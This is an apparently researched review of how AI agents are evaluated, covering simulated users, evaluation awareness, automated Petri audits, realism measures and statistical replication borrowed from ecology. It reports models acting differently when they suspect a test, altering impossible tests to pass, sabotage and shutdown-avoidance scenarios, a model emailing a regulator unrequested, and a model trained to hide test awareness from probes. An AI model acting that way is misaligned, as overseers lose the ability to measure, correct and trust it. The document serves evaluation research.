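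Their transcripts show two errors by simulated users that may explain this. When asked for a logo and banner for a video channel, one agent delivered the image files and another only supplied text to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, the real user complained that a program was not updating, while the simulated user named the faulty line and proposed a fix. Praising both results hides a difference between the agents, and proposing the fix probably helps weak agents more than strong ones.

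Reading transcripts is a poor way to catch such errors. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately made some simulated users faulty, for example by telling them to approve broken work, and asked people to identify the conversation with the faulty user in each pair. Participants were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The reference ranking also has a weakness, because it measures users' reactions rather than whether the work was done. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations. Of the conversations they rated satisfactory, 57.5 per cent had failed the task, almost the same as the overall failure rate of 57.3 per cent. A ranking by satisfaction could therefore differ from a ranking by success even if all the users were real.

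Bodhwani and colleagues also compared 25 agent configurations, using a model to rate their conversations with simulated customers. The ratings ranked the agents in nearly the same order as automatic checks of success did (a correlation of 0.94, or 0.93 when a different model played the customer). No people took part in those conversations, so the result supports the ratings but is little evidence of how well the simulated customers represent real ones. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the ratings ranked the worse one higher 31 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for pairs far apart. Developers choosing between two versions of an agent will often face a difference that small.

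Agents with similar success rates are hard to tell apart with human users too. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 65 per cent, a tester needs about 1,500 conversations with each agent. At the roughly 11 dollars per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, that is more than 16,000 dollars per agent. Developers cannot do this for every new version, so their reply is right to that extent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. A small set could reveal a large reversal in the ranking, but it would not show which of two similar agents is better.

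### Ordinary users and attackers in the background

Some parties in a test never speak to the agent. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 experts who build simulated computer networks. In most of these simulations, a defending agent learns by trial and error against a simulated attacker, and some also include simulated ordinary users.

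The experts warn that a simplistic or predictable attacker produces brittle defences. If the attacker always scans the whole network before breaking in, the agent can get a perfect score by learning to block scans, but that score doesn't measure how well it would stop a quieter intruder. Without simulated ordinary users, an agent may also learn defences that stop attacks but would disrupt normal traffic. In the extreme case, it could stop all attacks by disconnecting every computer, and the test would have no users for this to disrupt.

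Adding ordinary activity to a test also lowers the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose an agent flags 99 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of harmless actions. In a test with ten attacks and no other activity, every alarm is correct. If the test also includes 100,000 harmless actions, the agent raises about 1,000 false alarms and about ten true ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are correct. The same agent may then be useless to the person who has to check the alarms.

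These warnings are based on the experts' experience. A tester could measure both effects by running the same defending agent with and without ordinary users, and against a fixed attacker and an adaptive one. The adaptive attacker would be more realistic but would make runs harder to repeat, because its moves would depend on the agent's.

### Several agents at once

A test with one simulated customer pursuing one goal involves two interacting models, but the social setting is simple. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), in which an agent has to build a customer-service agent for a simulated client, sets out to "trade realism for control by design". The client is a single model with fixed requirements, and the documents it supplies are consistent with one another, so the grader has a known right answer. In real projects, several people may disagree or change their minds, and part of the job is to notice that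 the requirements conflict.

Agents can also influence one another, as they did through the message board in the OpenAI incident. A test of a single isolated copy could not have shown this. But the incident had no comparison group, so it does not show how much the presence of other agents changed each agent's behavior.

A controlled comparison would run ten copies of a model separately and ten together in a shared environment. If each copy alone took a harmful action in 1 per cent of runs, and the copies acted independently, at least one would do so in 9.6 per cent of groups of ten. A clearly higher rate in the shared environment would suggest that the copies encouraged or enabled one another, while a lower rate would suggest that they restrained one another. Both conditions would need the same tasks, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks and so are not fully independent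 even when run separately.

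## Agents that recognise a test

Algae cannot recognise an experiment, so ecologists do not need to hide it from them. Captive animals are more like AI agents, because they can pick up cues that experimenters give unintentionally. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse stopped tapping when the questioner made a small involuntary movement at the right number. The horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer. But Hans relied on a few simple cues, which Pfungst could remove, and nothing suggests that the horse understood the purpose of the questions.

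An agent can combine many weak cues, and may infer from them that it is being tested and what the test measures. If one cue is removed, the others may still be enough for the agent to infer this.

The inference can bias a result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed the UK AI Security Institute incident described earlier, distinguishes two beliefs. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if the consequences were real, so the test overestimates the risk. A model that recognises a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates the risk.

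### What a model mentions and what it can detect

Testers can count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. They can also show it a transcript and ask whether the transcript came from a test. Neither measurement shows whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, so testers need a separate experiment to find that out.

The rate at which models identify tests when asked and the rate at which they mention being tested spontaneously can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When the institute asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. The rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3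 per cent for Opus 4.6. A tester who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by four-fifths.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's spontaneous mentions of being tested as a lower bound on its awareness, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. It treats answers to a direct question as an upper bound, because the question may make the model look for signs it would otherwise have missed. The upper bound holds only if the model answers honestly, and nobody has yet found a way to check that.

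To measure detection, they gave models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about each. If *v* is 1 when the answer to a question points to a test and 0 otherwise, a transcript's score over *K* questions is

P(eval) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*_K) / *K*

They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

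Whether a model labels a transcript a test depends heavily on how the question is worded. On transcripts from a coding benchmark, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the task, but did so more than 89 per cent of the time when asked where the transcript came from. Both answers are defensible, because the benchmark consists of real bugs. The results also depend on which real transcripts are used for comparison. Every model that Li and colleagues used as a judge judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. A tester who compares models against a mixed collection can therefore get a different ranking by changing the mixture.

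OpenAI's measurements on GPT-5.2 show that the gap between tests and real use can be wide. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares real ChatGPT conversations with traditional evaluations, including mathematics problems, coding tasks and tests for scheming.

| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
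| GPT-5.2 classed the transcript as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasoned about how someone was overseeing or grading it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The first row comes from separate copies of GPT-5.2 that read the finished transcripts, so it shows what the model could detect. The model may have noticed less while it was working. The copies relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations they mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. When the researchers replayed real conversations with a new response from the model, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

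If format is the main cue, a model may fail to recognise a test that looks like ordinary work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its 5,733 prompts varied format and purpose independently, so that some tests looked like casual requests and some real requests looked like benchmark questions. One version of Gemma 2 fell from an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, barely better than guessing. The best model reached only 0.622 on them. These models are much smaller than GPT-5.2, which may be able to use other cues.

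### Looking for recognition inside the model

If testers could tell from a model's internal activity that it had recognised a test, they would not need to rely on what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the two kinds of prompt produce different activity, but the probe may have picked up the format of the prompts, so the result does not establish that a model recognised any particular prompt as a test.

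Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol gave them a label for each prompt. They then applied ten linear probes and two other kinds of method to the model's activity before the symbol, but none could reliably predict whether the symbol would appear.

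The researchers consider this an easy case, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. With no extra instructions, it used the symbol in 90.8 per cent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but never in a set of staged scenes that tempt an agent to misbehave. The symbol is therefore weak evidence of how models recognise staged scenes, which matter more for testing agents. The failure on simple cues is still a reason to distrust a probe that detects no awareness in an agent test.

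### Whether behaviour changes

Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models with and without an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when the sentence said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when it said that the situation was real. Some of the caution may therefore come from any hint that the answer matters, and not only from the prospect of being assessed. Across their experiments, measures of detection, behaviour change and internal control were only weakly related, with one significant correlation out of 15.

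An agent's belief about what a test is for may matter more than whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks at OpenAI in which agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially improved its performance, while telling it a wrong one made its performance worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated wrong objectives. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

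*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in a honeypot, a scene built to tempt a model into cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from one environment. The sentence also strongly hints at the objective, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's. Testing a sentence that mentioned a benchmark without saying what it measured would help to show whether Fable 5.2 reacted to being tested or to the hint about the objective.

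Other evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of testing. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in honeypots. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and others, who added statements about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects.

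A developer can know that a model's awareness of being tested matters without knowing how to correct for it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect. This omission is serious because awareness could have made the model more cautious, more reckless or a mixture of both. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment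 assessment because the model being tested seemed to recognise the test.

### An automated audit, step by step

Many of these tests are automated audits, in which one AI model stages a scene for another. Petri, an open-source tool developed by Anthropic, is widely used for this. An auditor model runs the scene for the target model being tested, and a judge model scores the result.

A tester begins by writing a seed instruction, a short description of the scene and the behaviour to look for. One seed in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) calls for a program with a bug in how it writes tables. One of the program's automatic tests is failing and includes a condition that no correct code could meet.

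The auditor writes the target's standing instructions (the system prompt) and defines its tools. Then, posing as a user, it asks the target to fix the failing test by changing only the code. The target asks to open a file. The file doesn't exist, so the auditor invents plausible contents and returns them as the tool's reply. When the target edits the code and asks to run the tests, the auditor invents the output too. If the target refuses or mentions being tested, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach. At the end, the judge reads the transcript and scores it, for example on whether the target changed the impossible condition to make the test pass.

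Testers can stage hundreds of scenes this way without building any software. But the auditor has to keep an invented world consistent over dozens of turns, and small errors can reveal the test. Kissane and colleagues examined why a judge model had correctly identified audits. It often described the scene as "too clean" or pointed to unrealistic users and artificial pressure.

Rolling back a conversation also complicates the count of how often the target recognises a test. Suppose the target mentions a test in the first version, and the auditor then rolls back and produces a second version in which it does not. The rate of awareness is 0 per cent if the tester counts only the last version, 50 per cent if the tester averages the two, and 100 per cent if a mention in either version is enough. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports all three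 measures separately.

### Realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues measured realism by giving a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the audit:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge chose the audit / all pairs

A judge that could not tell the two apart would give a result of 50 per cent. The measure can detect recognition that a model never mentions. Models asked about one transcript at a time sometimes confidently class real use as a test, and the measure avoids this problem too.

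Ordinary Petri audits of coding tasks with impossible tests had a realism win rate of 4.6 per cent. The rate rose to 32.8 per cent when Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and program code to copy or adapt. This did not significantly affect how often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated by altering the tests. The unrealistic audits therefore seem to have produced a usable result for this model and behaviour, though the researchers warn that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is in deployment.

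Real material helped less in conversations without code. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving the auditor a tool that wrote realistic user messages. The first message became more realistic, but the whole transcript did not, because the conversation still developed unnaturally.

### Realism of the environment and of the task

A perfect imitation of a coding tool can still look like a test if the task is strange enough. Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore separate the realism of the task, which is what the agent has to do, from that of the environment, which includes the tools, their outputs and the user's manner.

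The researchers started with records of their own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model summarised the task in each record, and an improved version of Petri staged the same tasks, so any difference between the originals and the staged versions would come mainly from the environment. The researchers also staged a second set of tasks in which the agent could sabotage AI safety research.

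When the tasks were the same, the models could hardly tell staged versions from real ones. The best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the staged version in 62 per cent of pairs, and most did worse than chance. The models recognised the sabotage scenes as staged much more easily, often because the stakes were higher than in the staff's everyday work.

Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. Adding real system prompts and code left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the task to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real prompts and code to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3 per cent.

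Suspicion that comes from the environment is an enclosure artifact, since a real coding tool would not cause it, but suspicion that comes from the task may not be. Souly and colleagues point out that the same tasks would also make an agent suspicious if they occurred in deployment, so a test that provokes this suspicion can still represent deployment. Kissane and colleagues found some support for this when they compared real transcripts with one another and the judge tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. An audit of a harmful request might therefore score below 50 per cent when compared with everyday coding work, even if its environment were perfect. A fairer comparison would use real conversations about equally unusual tasks, but there are few of these, and none for some dangerous tasks.

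### Two ways to make audits more realistic

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap with two methods. The first, critique refinement, improves each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it. The auditor drafts a message or tool reply, a separate copy of the target model criticises it, and the auditor revises it. Another copy of the target then chooses whichever version looks more like deployment. In the main experiment, the auditor produced four drafts and put each through two rounds of revision, and the four winners then competed. Each action was therefore selected from 12 versions through 11 comparisons.

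The second method, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding harness, such as Claude Code. It intercepts the messages between the harness and the model so that the auditor can still control the scenario. The auditor no longer has to imitate the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders, because the harness supplies the real ones. Anthropic now offers DISH as an add-on to Petri.

The researchers tested critique refinement on 149 seeds of many kinds and DISH on 24 coding seeds, 12 of which were rewordings of the other 12. Only the DISH experiment included Opus 4.7.

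| Target model | Win rate before critique refinement | After | Win rate before DISH | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In the coding scenes, combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, reaching 9 per cent for GPT-5.5. Critique refinement also reduced spontaneous mentions of testing, while DISH alone left them about the same.

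Most audits remain easy to recognise despite these gains. After critique refinement, Opus 4.8 still picked out the audit in 93 per cent of pairs. Only the DISH results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. The researchers also restaged 50 real coding tasks, as Souly and colleagues had done, and compared each with its original. Neither method alone raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20 per cent. In the earlier study, the best model was right in 62 per cent of pairs, equivalent to a win rate of 38 per cent. The lower win rates may reflect differences in the studies' set-ups and real transcripts, but newer models may also be better at spotting a staged environment.

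Each target model judged its own audits, so the rows of the table do not rank the audits by realism. A low figure for Opus 4.8 may mean that it is good at recognising tests, not that its audits were worse. The judging model also criticised the drafts, chose between them and decided the final win rate, so part of the improvement may be specific to its criteria. A target trying to pass could in principle steer the audit in a harmless direction. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not study it further.

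### What realism cost

The researchers also scored how closely each audit followed its seed instruction, a form of experimental control that shows whether the target received the treatment the tester intended. As realism rose, adherence fell for all four models in the main experiment. The fall was largest for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To find the cause, they replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the criticism. GPT-5.5's criticism took the purpose of the scene into account about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. The experiment used only ten seeds, but it suggests that a better critic could prevent much of the loss of adherence. Win rates also rose among the audits that stayed close to their seeds, so drift from the seeds does not explain all of the gain in realism.

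Critique refinement uses a lot of computing power, which could instead be used for more attempts. The researchers tested this alternative by giving the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and letting it roll back, which produced a median of 5 to 9 versions of each scene, depending on the target. The worst behaviour in any version was more serious than in the refined audits, but the versions that contained it were far less realistic. Choosing the most realistic version instead gave a win rate of 18 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28 per cent for critique refinement on the same seeds.

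Part of the advantage of more attempts is arithmetic. If an agent misbehaves in 10 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of eight will show misbehaviour 57 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57

Repeated attempts are a good way to find out whether an agent can misbehave at all, but the worst of eight attempts is a poor estimate of how often it does. A tester who wants a rate has to count every attempt, and would gain more from making each one realistic.

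Realism also changed the kind of misconduct that the audits found. The overall score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, much of GPT-5.5's misconduct was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to drop the matter and had nobody else to contact. The more realistic audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests in the original audits but went along with similar harm when it was part of routine work.

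### When measured sabotage falls to near zero

Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar that tested Google's Gemini agents with Gram, an auditing framework similar to Petri. In that study, more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced the measured rate of sabotage to near zero.

One explanation is that earlier tests overstated the risk. An agent may sabotage a project in an artificial scene because the auditor pushes it to, or because it thinks nothing is real, and both reasons might be absent in deployment. OpenAI's finding that six models did worse in safety tests than in real use supports this explanation. But more realistic audits found more misconduct in Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that the explanation doesn't hold for every model.

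The other explanation is that the new tests no longer reach the conditions in which an agent would commit sabotage. The measured rate is a product:

measured rate = share of runs with a real temptation × rate of sabotage when tempted

Suppose every run of an old test contains a temptation and the agent gives in 5 per cent of the time. If only one run in ten of a more realistic test contains the same temptation, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent, although the agent has not changed. GPT-5.5's calmer behaviour in the refined audits seems to have a similar cause. The low rate may still be a fair estimate for deployment if such temptations are equally rare there, but it would not show how often the agent gives in when tempted.

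An agent may behave well only when it suspects a test. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of their four models, but they note that a model might attempt sabotage only when very confident that nobody would catch it. Their sabotage scenes were still recognisable as tests, so the result cannot rule out that possibility. A near-zero rate of misbehaviour in a recognisable test is weaker evidence of safety than the same rate in a test that the agent takes for ordinary work.

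The Gram result combines two changes, more realism and fewer nudges. A tester could separate their effects by running artificial and realistic scenes, each with and without nudges. Every run would need the same opportunity for sabotage, and the tester would have to check the transcripts to confirm that the agent had come across it. If removing the nudges eliminated sabotage in both kinds of scene, the earlier rates mostly measured the agent's response to pressure. If sabotage disappeared only in the realistic scenes, the agent had probably been responding to signs that the situation was staged.

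## Replication and independent samples

Testers often run the same few tasks many times. The precision of the resulting score depends on how many of the runs are independent, so a thousand runs may provide less evidence than they appear to. Ecologists had the same problem when they took many samples from one place.

### Leaf bags in one lake

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, illustrates the error with an example of leaves rotting on a lake bed. An ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves decay at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres. She fills sixteen net bags with leaves, puts eight at one spot 1 metre down and the other eight at one spot 10 metres down, and measures the loss after a month. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

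The test shows only that the two spots differ. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, for example because one was muddier. The eight bags are repeated measurements of one place, so the ecologist has a single independent unit at each depth. Hurlbert calls the error of treating such measurements as independent units pseudoreplication. To compare the depths, she needs to spread the bags over several spots at each depth, and to generalise to other lakes she needs several lakes.

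Adding bags at the same two spots makes a false result more likely. Suppose depth has no effect, the decay rate varies between spots with standard deviation τ, and bags at one spot vary with standard deviation σ. With *n* bags at each spot, the true variance of the difference exceeds the variance that the test assumes by a factor of

1 + *n*τ²/σ²

If τ is half of σ, a test meant to have a 5 per cent false alarm rate has a rate of about 26 per cent with 8 bags per spot and 89 per cent with 800.

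Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27 per cent of them, or 48 per cent of those that used statistical tests. Some studies had several tanks per treatment but connected each treatment's tanks to a single water supply, so a contaminant in one tank could spread to all the tanks in that treatment and no others. Hurlbert also insists on mixing the treatments in space and time, so that a chance event is unlikely to affect only one treatment.

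### Whether to replicate whole lakes

Few ecologists can find several similar lakes to study. In *Replication and Treatment Strength in Whole-Lake Experiments* (1989), Carpenter used simulations to estimate how many lakes they would need to detect the effect of predatory fish on algal growth. With five treated lakes and five reference lakes, a standard test detected the effect in more than 80 per cent of simulated experiments if the researchers changed the mass of predatory fish tenfold and maintained the change for at least three to five years.

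He found that using only two or three lakes per treatment creates a great risk of wrongly concluding that the treatment had no effect. In a standard *t* test, if lakes within a treatment vary with standard deviation *s*, two lakes per treatment give a significant result only when the treatment means differ by at least 4.3*s*. With five lakes per treatment, a difference of 1.5*s* is enough.

Carpenter (1990), in *Large-Scale Perturbations*, warned that too little replication may be worse than none if the experimenter ignores the weakness of the test. A second pair of lakes adds information, but an ecologist with two pairs may misread a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, while one with a single pair knows that the test cannot settle the matter. Carpenter preferred a series of single pairs, started in different years and places, to a replicated experiment in one region.

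Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, argued that scale should come before replication. If rival hypotheses predict the same result in a small plot, no number of small plots can decide between them. Researchers can add replication later by repeating a large experiment elsewhere and combining the results, but they cannot add scale to a finished small one. He also defended the use of statistics on a single treated system. In his account, the probability of seeing the observed difference without a treatment effect is

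*p*₀ = *p*ₛ + *p*ₗ − *p*ₛ*p*ₗ

Here *p*ₛ is the probability that sampling error and random variation within the sites would produce the result, and *p*ₗ is the probability that some other local factor would. Statistical methods can estimate *p*ₛ, but estimating *p*ₗ takes knowledge of the system.

Hurlbert replied in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* (2004) that Oksanen had misunderstood the term. Pseudoreplication is an error of analysis, and a researcher who runs an experiment without replicates commits it only by claiming that a test on samples from within the units proves a treatment effect. He pointed out that he had never applied the label to the early work on Lake 227, which had no replicate lake. He also doubted that combining many noisy, unreplicated experiments would give a clear answer.

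Oksanen's formula shows where Oksanen and Hurlbert disagree. If *p*ₛ is 0.01 and *p*ₗ is 0.2, *p*₀ is 0.208. Taking more samples can reduce *p*ₛ almost to zero, but *p*₀ stays at about 0.2. Oksanen's argument therefore works when the predicted change is so large that no local factor could plausibly explain it. Hurlbert's objection is decisive for small differences, because two lakes always differ somewhat and a prediction of the direction will be right half the time by chance. Developers often compare agents whose scores are only a few points apart, so their problem is closer to the one Hurlbert describes.

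### Learning from a single treated system

An ecologist with one treated lake can compare the gap between it and a reference lake before and after the treatment. Suppose algae rise from 12 to 30 units in the treated lake and from 10 to 14 in the reference lake. The gap grows from 2 to 16, so the estimated effect is 14 units. This comparison removes the effect of weather that changes both lakes equally, but an event that affects only the treated lake would still bias the estimate.

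A long series of measurements can show whether a change is larger than the usual fluctuations. Carpenter describes an analysis of ozone in Los Angeles from 1956 to 1972. Ozone fell abruptly, by about eight times the standard error of the estimate, after a new freeway diverted traffic and a law changed the composition of petrol. After a later law on engine design, ozone declined each summer but not measurably in winter. The analysis made chance an unlikely explanation, but it could not prove that the freeway and the laws caused the declines, or separate the freeway's effect from that of the petrol law, which came at about the same time.

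Researchers can also compare rival explanations directly. Each model *M* starts with a prior probability, which they update according to how well it predicts the data *Y*:

P(*M* | *Y*) = P(*Y* | *M*) P(*M*) / Σ P(*Y* | *M*ᵢ) P(*M*ᵢ)

Carpenter applied this method to seven models of how a pesticide moved among the water, sediment and fish of one pond. With equal priors, one model ended with a probability of 0.97, another with 0.03, and the other five with probabilities close to zero. The result depends on which models are included, because the method assigns no probability to any other explanation.

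Hurlbert describes a valid test without replicates. The researcher gives each of several units a different dose, fits a line through the results, and estimates the error from the scatter around the line. A tester could do the same with one server at each of eight sizes, instead of four small servers and four large ones.

### Larger tanks and the cost of replication

Large experimental units cost more, but an experimenter may need fewer of them. In the Maryland tanks, Petersen and colleagues found that variation among the three replicates of each size fell exponentially as the tanks grew. The number of replicates needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of that variation. If larger tanks halve the variation, the experimenter needs a quarter as many, so the larger design is cheaper if each tank costs less than four times as much.

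Extra sampling uses up some of the saving, because zooplankton were more unevenly spread within the larger tanks. The pattern may not extend to whole lakes, because natural lakes differ before an experiment begins, whereas the Maryland team filled its replicate tanks with similar water and sediment.

### Fifty tasks and a thousand runs

In an agent test, each task corresponds to a spot on the lake bed, and each run to a bag of leaves. Suppose a tester draws *T* tasks at random from the kind of work the agent will do and runs each one *R* times. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the agent's true success rate differs between tasks, with variance σ_b². Results also differ between runs of the same task, with average variance σ_w².

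The average of *R* runs of one task has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/*R*, because repetition averages out the luck of each run but not the difficulty of the task. Averaging over *T* independent tasks divides the whole expression by *T*:

Var(mean) = σ_b²/*T* + σ_w²/(*TR*)

Suppose a test has 50 tasks with 20 runs each, a mean score of 0.6, a between-task variance of 0.08 and a within-task variance of 0.16. The variance of the mean is 0.08/50 + 0.16/1,000 = 0.00176, so the standard error is its square root, about 0.042. A tester who treated all 1,000 runs as independent would calculate a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 0.015, and a 95 per cent interval of 0.57 to 0.63 instead of 0.52 to 0.68.

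Even unlimited runs of these 50 tasks could reduce the standard error only to 0.040. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 200 tasks, with five runs each, would reduce it to 0.024. New tasks cost money to write, however. If a task costs *c*_T to create and *c*_R per run, the most precise test for a fixed budget uses

*R* = √((σ_w²/σ_b²) × (*c*_T/*c*_R))

In this example, the best number of runs per task is 10 if a task costs 50 times as much as a run, and 2 if it costs twice as much.

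Real tests differ widely in how much repetition helps. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent ran 50 computer tasks five times each. It got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on 2 tasks and in none on 6. Its success rate was 87.2 per cent, and the formula gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, only slightly below the 4.8 expected from a single run per task. Repetition helps much more in *AgentLens* (2026), which deliberately used a mid-range model. That model passed 15 of 32 scenarios every time, failed 1 every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

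The relevant standard error depends on the question. If the tester wants to know how much the score would change on a second run of the same tasks, only the second term of the formula counts, and the standard error in the worked example is 0.013. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports the two kinds of error separately. Treating all runs as independent understates the uncertainty about new tasks and overstates the variation between reruns. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), for example, the rerun error for 512 runs on 128 tasks was 1.01 percentage points, but treating all the runs as independent would have given 1.75 points.

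Some published confidence intervals still treat repeated runs of the same task as independent. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. They give Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 73.9 per cent, plus or minus 4.1 points, which treats all 445 runs as independent. If all five runs of each task had the same result, the interval for new tasks would be plus or minus 9.1 points. The correct margin for new tasks lies between these two figures. Gupta and colleagues use their intervals to check scores that AI companies have published for the same tasks, so the error matters most to readers who apply the intervals to command-line work in general.

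Sample-size inflation can be much larger when a test has few prompts and many repeats. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold and made the standard error roughly ten times too small.

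### Tasks that share an environment

Fifty tasks on one simulated file server are not fifty independent tasks either. If the server has unusually clear folder names, all of them become easier. With *E* environments, *K* tasks in each and *R* runs of each task, the variance has three terms:

Var(mean) = σ_e²/*E* + σ_t²/(*EK*) + σ_w²/(*EKR*)

Suppose that 0.03 of the earlier between-task variance of 0.08 comes from differences between servers, and that the 50 tasks are spread over five servers. The standard error then doubles from 0.042 to 0.085. With all 50 tasks on one server it would be 0.18, and the tester could not estimate this error from the data, because data from one server can't show how much servers vary.

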